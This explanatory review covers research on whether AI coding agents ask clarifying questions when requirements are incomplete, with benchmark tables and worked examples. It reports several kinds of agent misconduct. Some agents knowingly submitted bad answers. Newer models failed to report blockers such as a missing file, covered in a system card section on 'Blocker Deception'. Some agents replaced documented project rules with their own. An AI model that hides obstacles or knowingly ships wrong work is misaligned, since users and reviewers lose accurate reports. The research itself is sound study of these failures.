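Most coding benchmarks, the standard problem sets companies use to compare their models, leave nothing to ask about, so an agent can do very well on them without asking any questions. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* points out that *HumanEval*, *MBPP* and *BigCodeBench* all use short, well-defined requirements. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from GitHub, but its makers left out reports that lacked necessary information, as *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains.

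If a task does contain a gap, the scoring favours guessing. The tests check only whether the code works, so an agent that guesses a missing value correctly gets the same mark as one that asks. Trinh and colleagues see the same fault in training. Companies train models to complete tasks and to give answers that people prefer, and neither goal penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. If a model practises on tasks where nobody can answer its questions, asking can never raise its score, while guessing sometimes will.

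### A benchmark built from gaps

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench, the benchmark with the "quick pit stops" request, to test what ordinary scoring doesn't measure. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could already solve. In 150, the agent changes a large existing code base, and in the other 150 it writes a database query to answer a question. Trained annotators then removed or obscured information until each task had three to five gaps, called blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

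Under the annotators' rules, each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct result, and have one exact answer. Closing one gap could not reveal the answer to another. The answer could not appear anywhere the agent might look, so the team also compressed each project's change history into a single entry. The agent also had to be unable to guess the answer. For example, a missing retry count didn't qualify if the answer was three, because an experienced developer would try three anyway.

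Independent reviewers went over each task five or six times. Automated checks then required that the reference models pass the task no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions. At least one model also had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers, so that a failure would not simply mean the task was too hard.

The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. This model compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the model gives the exact answer, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant. A question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one, so an agent that asks three good questions in one message has to ask again. In a comparison with human judges, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted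 91% of the relevant ones.

Trinh and colleagues write on the benchmark's public page that the agents are told that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that they should ask when they can't find something out from their surroundings.

### How the questions are scored

*Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap. *Recall* is the share of the gaps that it asks about. Ask-F1 combines the two:

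Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The deletion ticket has three gaps: the meaning of "inactive", the meaning of "delete", and the finance rule. Suppose an agent asks two questions. One, about customers who pay but never log in, targets a gap. The other is about which table stores the login dates, which the agent could have looked up. The agent's precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, so its Ask-F1 is 40%. A second agent asks 20 questions, three of which close the three gaps. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 15%, so its Ask-F1 is 26%.

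The formula's result is close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. It also counts a missed gap and a wasted question as comparable faults, but the manager might well prefer answering 20 questions to losing accounts that the shop has to keep.

### What the agents did

Trinh and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as passed if at least one attempt succeeded.

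| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
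| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69.1% of software tasks when it had full information and 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing. The tasks had an average of 3.6 gaps each. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, but about three quarters of the questions were irrelevant, and it closed only 34.6% of the gaps. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, so they couldn't have closed much more than half of the gaps even if every question had closed one.

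The pass rates understate how well the agents noticed gaps, because one open gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 60% chance of closing each of a task's four gaps would close all of them in only 13% of attempts. Recall is therefore the better measure of whether an agent noticed a gap.

Claude and Gemini detected far more gaps in the database tasks than in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks resemble common engineering work, so a model can always fill a gap with a familiar answer, while a phrase like "overcrowded school" in a database task plainly needs a definition. This can't fully explain the difference, because both GPT models had higher recall on the software tasks.

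There are no scores for human engineers on these tasks. The nearest comparison is with the student analysts, who raised 32% of the unclear points during their interviews, close to Claude's and Gemini's results on the software tasks. Many of the students' unclear points may have been trivial, though, while every gap in HiL-Bench prevents a correct result. Still, the comparison suggests that people also miss most gaps.

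### Gaps that appear only during the work

Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that had to ask questions without investigating first. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the simulated colleague, but no way to inspect the database, read the business rules or run a query. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

Most of the loss was in cases of missing or ambiguous information. For example, the agent can't ask which of seven similar rating columns the user means until it has seen the columns. The loss was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

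The annotators designed the gaps to surface during the work, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary tickets. But the direction matches how people behave, since most questions in the Eclipse and Mozilla bug reports came after the first day. A team that wants its agent to ask all its questions at the start should at least let it read the code and data first, and even then some gaps will appear only when it runs something.

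### Three ways to go wrong

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by what had gone wrong. Each company's models failed in a characteristic way.

The GPT models tended to form a wrong belief and act on it with confidence. On database tasks, wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of the models' reasoning failures. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but silently dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another, it used a database column even though its background information stated that the column did not exist. Being able to ask made almost no difference to these models because they seldom saw a reason to do so.

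Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems than at acting on them. It used two to five times as much text as the other models, explored at length, and sometimes reasoned explicitly that a task was impossible before submitting an empty result. Trinh and colleagues report that in one class of failures, it knowingly submitted a bad answer in nine of 20 cases (45%), all from database tasks in which it had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it still knowingly submitted a bad answer in eight of 20 cases.

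Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the simulated colleague an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them targeted a gap.

Given the deletion ticket, an agent that fails in the first way doesn't notice that "inactive" has two readings, so better detection would help it. That wouldn't help an agent that fails in the second way, which writes in its reasoning that the coffee subscriber is a problem but deletes the account anyway.

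Trinh and colleagues conclude that these habits come from the models rather than the tasks, but their evidence is much stronger for the database tasks. On software tasks, the models failed in more similar ways. All of them left work half finished or skipped checks, and the researchers found no case of a model reporting that a task couldn't be done.

### Training an agent to ask

If agents ask badly because nothing in their training rewards asking well, a different reward should help. Trinh and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained one version on 120 software tasks and another on 120 database tasks, and tested on 30 unseen tasks of each kind.

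During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found, but it earned none for writing code that worked.

This reward encourages agents to ask a lot of questions. In a task with four gaps, a relevant question earns 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new gap. A company that accounted for the disruption to its staff would probably want a higher threshold.

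Both versions improved in precision and recall, and they also passed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on passing. One version was trained only on database tasks and the other only on software tasks. Each also asked better questions on the other kind of task, though it improved less there than on the kind it was trained on. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of recognising when it can't resolve something alone.

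Part of the gain may come from models learning how to phrase questions for the simulated colleague, which rejects broad questions and answers one point at a time. Both kinds of task use the same colleague, so this skill alone could improve results on both. A test with real people, or with a different simulation, would show whether it did.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different types of missing information affect an agent's success, then based the training reward on those measurements. This would teach an agent to prefer questions whose answers change the result, whereas HiL-Bench weights every gap equally.

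### Asking because the instructions say so

In HiL-Bench, agents are told that they can ask questions, and every task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether agents would ask unprompted or can distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested both. They used a language model to shorten the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. A second model played the user and had access to the original report.

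The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. The researchers then randomly gave each agent either the full or the shortened report, with instructions that encouraged asking to varying degrees. The mildest told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Missed gaps, mild instruction | Missed gaps, strong instruction | Needless questions, mild | Needless questions, strong |
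|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

"Missed gaps" is the share of shortened reports for which the agent asked no questions, and "needless questions" is the share of full reports for which it asked at least one.

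A stronger instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not the report was complete. It made DeepSeek ask less, and Qwen never asked at all. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better in both respects. These models are old now, but the results suggest that a line such as "ask if unclear" in an agent's instructions may not have the intended effect, so a team would have to test it on the model it uses.

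The test could overstate how well agents notice gaps, because an agent could spot many of the shortened reports from their length alone, which wouldn't help with a ticket that seems complete. It could also understate this ability, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns. An agent that spent those turns reading the code and then asked an excellent question would count as having missed the gap.

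Two benchmarks of short programming problems disagree about how well models detect gaps. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) scored eleven agents' first replies to problems that were missing the goal or a technical condition, or that had a vague term in place of a precise one. The agents' questions covered 77% to 87% of the main points that needed clarifying, and Li and colleagues conclude that detection is largely solved for standard tasks.

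Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They deleted information from 419 problems to create one to three gaps in each. In one example, the program must output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn the model had to either ask one question or write the code. Most of the models asked too few questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, while the average problem had 1.65 gaps, so it asked about at most 18% of the gaps.

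The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, covered 85% of the main points in ClarEval. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues told every agent to seek clarification, and every one of their problems had something to clarify, so asking was always right. Fang and colleagues let the model decide whether to ask. It could evidently produce suitable questions when told to, but it usually chose not to ask when the decision was its own. Removing a problem's entire goal also leaves a more obvious gap than deleting one sentence, which may explain some of the difference.

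Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with extended reasoning switched on, 0.24 per problem. Fang and colleagues suspect that reasoning mostly strengthens a model's work on an interpretation it has already chosen. If so, this would be similar to subconscious disambiguation in people.

### Which questions agents ask, and when

Agents also differ in what they ask. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced every agent to ask something, Claude Sonnet 4 first explored the code and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave and how it failed. Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked six questions, including some it could have answered by reading the code. The two got about the same amount of new information, according to an automated measure.

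DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any existing workarounds. Claude Haiku 3.5 always asked three questions that followed a fixed template, whatever the problem, so a user would soon stop reading them carefully.

Whether models ask also depends on the kind of gap. The models that Fang and colleagues tested were fairly good at asking about units and the precision of numbers, but they rarely asked how to break a tie between two equal items, or whether several updates should happen one by one or all at once. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the gaps about comparisons. These categories seem to contain only a handful of gaps each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern is plausible because a missing unit is easier to notice than a missing rule for ties. Li and colleagues likewise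 found that vague words such as "clean up" gave agents more trouble than missing information.

Agents also tend to stop after one good question. On problems with two gaps, the best model in ClarifyCodeBench asked about both only 8% of the time. With three gaps, almost no model asked about them all. One answer may make the rest of the request seem clear. An agent could make the same mistake with the deletion ticket, because once it has settled what "inactive" means, it can write a complete program without asking about "delete" or thinking of finance.

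Fang and colleagues' timing score does not penalise a model for stopping its questions too early. It gives a relevant question full credit in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third, then divides the total by the best possible total for that number of turns. A model that asks one relevant question about a problem with three gaps and then starts coding therefore gets a perfect score. Even so, the highest average was 0.30. A separate score for the number of rounds does penalise stopping too early, and the highest average on that score was 0.50.

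In ClarEval, agents took 1.5 to 2.4 turns on average to close each gap. GPT-5-Coder, the fastest, tended to put all its questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder, the slowest, asked about one point, waited for the answer, and only then identified another it needed to ask about. Bundling questions saves the user time, but the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench would have answered only one of them. An agent's rank therefore depends partly on how each benchmark handles bundled questions.

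The two benchmarks of short problems don't give the agent a code base to explore, so asking early has no drawback there. In a real project, an agent that asks in its first minute will miss the gaps it hasn't come across yet and will bother people with things it could have looked up.

### Do planted gaps exaggerate the problem?

HiL-Bench excludes every task that agents could often pass without asking, so it contains only gaps that agents can't reliably fill by guessing. The near-zero pass rates of agents that couldn't ask therefore result from how the tasks were selected and are not a finding about coding agents. Ordinary tickets also contain many gaps that a sensible guess will fill, and even the students who modelled a requirements document interpreted most of its ambiguities correctly.

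ClarifyCodeBench supports this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about very few of the gaps there, yet still solved 38.2% of the problems, compared with 48.8% when it had the complete text, so it must often have guessed well. It may also have seen some of the original problems in training, since they are public. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that Qwen 3 Coder, too, sometimes filled in missing details correctly from what it already knew. They also found that their shortened reports contained fewer concrete technical details than real users' incomplete reports.

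The objection is right about the pass rates. The fall from 69.1% to 9.4% doesn't measure the damage an agent does when it works from ordinary tickets without asking. To estimate that damage, a researcher would have to sample gaps from real tickets and find out how many a good guess would fill. None of these benchmarks does this.

This objection is much weaker against the recall figures. An agent with good judgment would guess when guessing is safe and ask when it isn't. Guessing is never safe in this benchmark, so such an agent should ask about nearly everything, but Claude Opus 4.6 asked about a third of the gaps in the software tasks. Because Trinh and colleagues excluded gaps that are safe to guess, their benchmark is a poor measure of harm but a reasonable test of whether an agent can tell when it needs to ask.

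In other ways the benchmarks are easier than a workplace. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is always available, knows every answer and never gets annoyed. In the shop, the agent's question would go to the manager who filed the ticket, and that manager may not know that finance has a rule. The benchmarks also can't measure how often agents ask in everyday use, because that depends on the instructions each company builds into its product and on what its users type.

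### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models do much better. In additional results from Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 asked about 55% of the gaps in software tasks and passed 32% of those tasks. No other model asked about more than half of the gaps. In early December 2026, the benchmark's public ranking had the following scores, each with a margin of error of about four to six points.

| Model | HiL-Bench score |
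|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The scores appear to be the share of all tasks, software and database together, that a model passed when it had to ask. They don't continue the scores in the paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 has 24 rather than 38.3, and Trinh and colleagues don't explain the difference. The rise within the ranking is still far too large to be noise. But progress has been uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.5, which has 39.7.

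It is less certain how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and Trinh and colleagues have shown that a model can learn to do better on tasks like these. The ranking also gives each model a single score, without recall or precision, so readers can't tell whether the top models notice more gaps or make better use of the answers.

Coding agents are still worse at asking about missing requirements than at coding. Scale Labs, which publishes the ranking, also runs SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of ordinary, well-described software tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of those tasks but scored 57% on HiL-Bench, where it has to find out what is missing. The two tests use different harnesses and HiL-Bench includes database work, so the 42-point gap is only approximate.

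GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, isn't in the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, but it conflicts with OpenAI's description of the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better than previous models at making the right call when instructions leave room for interpretation.

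### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user afterwards what it assumed or couldn't do. A reviewer who reads "I treated customers without a login as inactive" can object before anyone runs the program. If the agent says nothing, the reviewer has to find the gap on their own.

OpenAI tested whether its models mention obstacles that block their work, such as a missing file. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the new models failed to do so more often than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

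A missing file is easier for an agent to notice than an ambiguous word, because the agent gets an error message. Suppose the deletion ticket links to finance's list of accounts that the shop must retain, but the agent can't open the file. If the agent finishes the program without the list and reports only that the work is done, the manager will believe that those accounts are safe. She is worse off than if the ticket had never mentioned the list, because then she might have asked about exceptions herself.

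OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A team that runs the same models in its own harness would need to write similar instructions, and to test them by removing a file the agent needs and reading what the agent reports.

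## What agents build with and without answers

An agent that asks good questions can still deliver the wrong software, because it may misunderstand the answers or make mistakes in the code. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately tested what agents understood after questioning a client and what they then built.

### Projects with a client to question

The benchmark has 100 projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each job paid the freelancer at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the client's first request and later messages and picked out the requirements that mattered for delivery, including some the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the results. The benchmark has 512 requirements, about five per project, each with its own question and acceptance tests.

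The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. It can read the files and question a simulated client for any number of rounds, but it can't write the software yet. Once the agent decides it knows enough, its conversation and notes go into two separate runs. In one, it builds the software with nobody to ask. In the other, it answers questions about the requirements, and a judge model gives full marks for a correct answer and half marks for an incomplete one. The runs are separate because the questions could reveal requirements. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund would learn that some don't.

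A project passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

| Model | Projects passed | Score for understanding | Requirements met by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% |
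| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The project scores have margins of error of nine or ten points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage, because it chose the requirements and helped write the tests.

Astra's software met 88.5% of the requirements, but a third of its projects failed because a single unmet requirement fails a project. If unmet requirements were spread randomly across projects, about 54% of projects with five requirements would pass (0.885⁵). The actual pass rate is higher because the unmet requirements are concentrated in certain projects.

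### How much of the gap the questions closed

Two of the cheaper models also tried all 100 projects without a client, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

| | No client | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, projects passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, projects passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
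| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Complete requirements raised Luna's score by 69 points (from 6 to 75), and asking questions raised it by 43 (from 6 to 49). Questions therefore closed 62% of the gap (43/69). For GLM-5.3 Flash, they closed 52% (34/66).

The same calculation for individual requirements gives 81% for Luna and 76% for Flash. These figures are higher because one missing answer can make a whole project fail.

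Luna failed 51 projects after asking questions and 25 when given complete requirements, so about half of its failures came from information it hadn't obtained. The same was true of 32 of Flash's 61 failures. These are net figures, because a project can pass in one run and fail in the next by chance. Nobody ran the same comparison for Astra, so it's unknown how many of its 33 failures came from missing information.

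Luna with complete requirements passed more projects than Astra after asking questions, 75 against 67, although the difference is within the margin of error. In the standard test, Luna cost about $0.10 per project and Astra $5.39. A team that already has good requirements may therefore gain little from paying for the strongest model. However, the comparison leaves out the time it takes to write such complete requirements.

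These results probably make the agents' questioning look better than it would be in practice. The agents were told to clarify missing details, and agents ask far less without that instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client. It had the full requirements and was always available, and a second copy of the model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those first drafts were wrong. Without the checker, even a client with the full requirements would have misled the agent in at least 7% of its replies, and real clients seldom have a checker.

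The simulated client was less helpful than a person in one respect, because it was instructed to answer the agent's questions without volunteering unrelated requirements. A real client might mention a refund rule in passing.

The simulated client also knew every requirement before work began. In the real conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, and some clients may not have thought of them any sooner.

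When Li and colleagues also let Luna and Flash ask questions while coding, the results were much worse, even though this should have helped with gaps that appear only during the work. Luna passed 26% of projects, down from 49%, and Flash passed 13%, down from 39%. Both also scored lower on understanding. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The agents may also have started coding too early because they could ask again later. The result comes from two inexpensive models building mostly new software, where there is less existing code to reveal gaps.

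### Not knowing, misunderstanding and miscoding

Agents may fail to meet a requirement because they never learned of it. When the agents stopped asking, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. The agents knew more than these figures show, because a requirement counted only once the client had stated every important part of it, and the files filled in some of the rest. Even so, most of the models stopped asking while a large share of the requirements were still incomplete.

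An agent can also misunderstand a requirement that the client has stated. Of the requirements that the client had fully stated, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong and answered another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely. Astra got 8 of 249 wrong. Outright misunderstanding is therefore uncommon after a full answer, at least when a checker has made sure that the answer is accurate.

Finally, an agent can understand a requirement and still code it wrongly. In one project, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed data but accept an empty history. But its code first converted its input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into an empty history, so the program reported no error.

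When an agent answered a question correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. After an incorrect answer, the software passed 34% to 68% of the time. An agent can explain a requirement incorrectly and still build it correctly, perhaps because it works out the right behaviour while coding.

The published counts also show how the agents had answered the questions about the requirements that their software failed to meet.

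| Model | Requirements not met, of 512 | Answered correctly | Answered incompletely | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 39 (68%) | 12 (21%) | 6 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 35 (51%) | 14 (20%) | 20 (29%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 31 (33%) | 44 (47%) | 18 (19%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 119 | 40 (34%) | 43 (36%) | 36 (30%) |

Astra could correctly explain two thirds of the requirements that its software failed to meet, while Luna and Flash could explain about a third of theirs. All four models had a similar number of correctly explained failures (31 to 40). Astra did better overall mainly because it had far fewer failures with incomplete or incorrect answers.

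Astra's 39 correctly explained failures are not necessarily all coding mistakes, because the question may have prompted the agent to think of a case it hadn't considered while building. A developer might likewise forget about subscribers who never log in when she writes a query, but give a sensible answer at once when asked what should happen to them.

### Where failures begin in existing code

Most programmers change existing software more often than they build something new. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied where failures originated in 163 real bug fixes and new features from 31 Python or Java projects. They kept each request's original wording, then used the discussion and the final code to list the requirements it had left implicit, an average of 4.5 per task. For example, one request was to stop a program from removing spaces when it imported tab-separated files.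 It left implicit that the fix must not change how the program handled comma-separated files.

The agents had nobody to ask, so they had to infer such points from the request and the code. Three agent programs, each paired with six models, completed an average of 31.5% of the tasks. The best pairing completed 49.7%.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. It agreed with human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases. Agents first went wrong by failing to recognise a requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing. They first went wrong in planning in 5.5% to 17.8% of runs, and in coding in 7.4% to 37.4%.

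Those percentages include successful runs. On average, 46.7% of runs failed at the requirements or planning stage and 68.5% failed for any reason, so about two thirds of the failures (46.7/68.5) began before coding. Assigning each failure to its earliest stage inflates that share. If an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the run counts only as a requirements failure, even though it might have failed with complete instructions.

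The program around the model also seems to affect why the agent fails. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. In Codex, 26.4% of its runs failed because of requirements and 23.9% because of coding, while in Claude Code the figures were 40.5% and 7.4%. A team that compared only completion rates would miss that better requirements would probably help more with Claude Code.

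### Requirements that arrive late

In many real sessions, users state some requirements only after the agent has begun. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. They judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), 87.6% of the tasks reconstructed from real sessions drew on at least one message after the first. That figure is higher partly because it counts any later message that contributed to a requirement, even if the first message had left out nothing essential.

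Users seldom change the goal. In *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection Liu and colleagues took their sessions from, users redirected the goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected details of the agent's work.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks. Each task had the same final requirements however the user supplied them.

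| How the user gave the requirements | Average success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of what didn't work | 64.1% | 72.1% |

This differs from the Upwork results, in which complete requirements gave the best software. The Upwork agents never received the answers they failed to ask for, while here every agent heard about every requirement its software didn't already meet. Working in stages also gave the agent several sessions instead of one and let it concentrate on one addition at a time. The table therefore supports dividing a large job into stages, but doesn't show that withholding information helps.

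When new requirements contained information the agents couldn't have had earlier, the agents built 77.3% of them correctly at the first attempt. Of the stages that failed their tests, only 15.4% worked completely after the user reported the problem and the agents made two more attempts. Agents also broke features that had worked, and 11.4% of requirements that had passed failed a later check. A manager who adds a rule for closed accounts to a finished deletion program should therefore recheck the old rules as well.

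A change can also arrive while the agent is working. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved agents' work partway through a task, then continued it once undisturbed and once with a change to the requirements, the code or the surroundings. All 17 systems succeeded less often after a change. This tests disruption more fairly than the comparison of stages does, because both continuations start from the same point.

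Late requirements may also waste work. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a blog post about Jiang and others' study of 3,553 real coding sessions, reports that agents removed or replaced about twice as many of their own lines after a late requirement as after comparable edits. A stricter comparison reportedly lowered the ratio to 1.66, with a margin of error that just included no difference. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the experiments.

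People often discover what they prefer when they see a first version, and asking them at the start can't reveal a preference they don't yet have. So the post's conclusion that users could have stated most late requirements at the start doesn't follow from the fact that 82% expressed a preference.

### When the request differs from what the user needs

Users often know that something is wrong without knowing why. In 53% of the 13,530 real sessions that changed code in *UserSWE* (2026), the user began with a clear symptom but no view about its cause. Such a user may ask for a fix that makes things worse.

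Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. Asking the owner whether to retry the payment wouldn't help, because the owner believes the payment failed.

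They built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software and 24 in research, each with five requirements. The user's first instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. It is instructed to treat the request as evidence of what the user needs and to investigate.

Eight leading models succeeded on 61% to 83% of the tasks at the first attempt when given complete instructions, but on only 3% to 28% when given the user's partial instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 64% to 11%. The size of the drop depends on how much the designers removed from the instructions, so it can't predict how agents will do with ordinary tickets, but it does show that agents often fail to use information available to them.

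After each failed attempt, the simulated user reported what had gone wrong in practice, such as a customer paying twice. Even after four attempts, the eight models succeeded on only 23% to 63% of the tasks. They often fixed the reported case without meeting the rule behind it. With complete instructions, the same models met 84% of the requirements they had failed to fix promptly, so the reported requirements were mostly within their ability.

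Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models, including four small ones. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent never fixed a problem that showed up in a test it ran, and in 10 it followed a mistaken belief of the user's that the records contradicted. Another 24 attempts broke down, for example into endless repetition. Writing a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it.

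The deletion ticket could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the manager believes that customers who don't log in have left the shop. If the agent asks whether "inactive" means "no login", the manager will confidently say yes. A more useful question is whether the manager wants to delete thousands of customers who are still paying, but the agent can ask that only if it checks the payment records first.

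Users also have needs that come from their circumstances. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added such needs to 100 existing coding tasks. For example, a shop owner can't install software, and a student needs an explanation of the repair. To pass a task, an agent must produce working software and meet the user's extra requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 48% of the tasks, although tasks that didn't run or that the graders couldn't score also counted as failures.

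GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than the one in the Upwork test, passed 19% of the tasks, compared with 45% when the extra requirements were absent. Some of this drop is by design, because Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that Luna could solve in their original form but not with the additions. But Luna passed only 20% even when it received all the extra requirements at the start, so not having them earlier was evidently not its main problem.

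In one task for a shop owner, the agent wrote a fix and a script to undo it. It then tested the script, which removed the fix, and delivered the project unchanged.

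## Which specification errors agents are likely to carry into production

A wrong guess does customers no harm if somebody corrects it before release. It reaches production only if the agent fails to find the answer in the code or records, gets no usable answer from a person, guesses wrong, and nobody catches the mistake in review or testing. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives a rough estimate of how many specification errors ship:

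errors shipped = n × (1 − r) × (1 − a × q) × w × (1 − d)

| Input | Meaning | Example value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Number of specification gaps | 100 | A round number |
| r | Share that the agent settles from code and records | 0.5 | Assumed |
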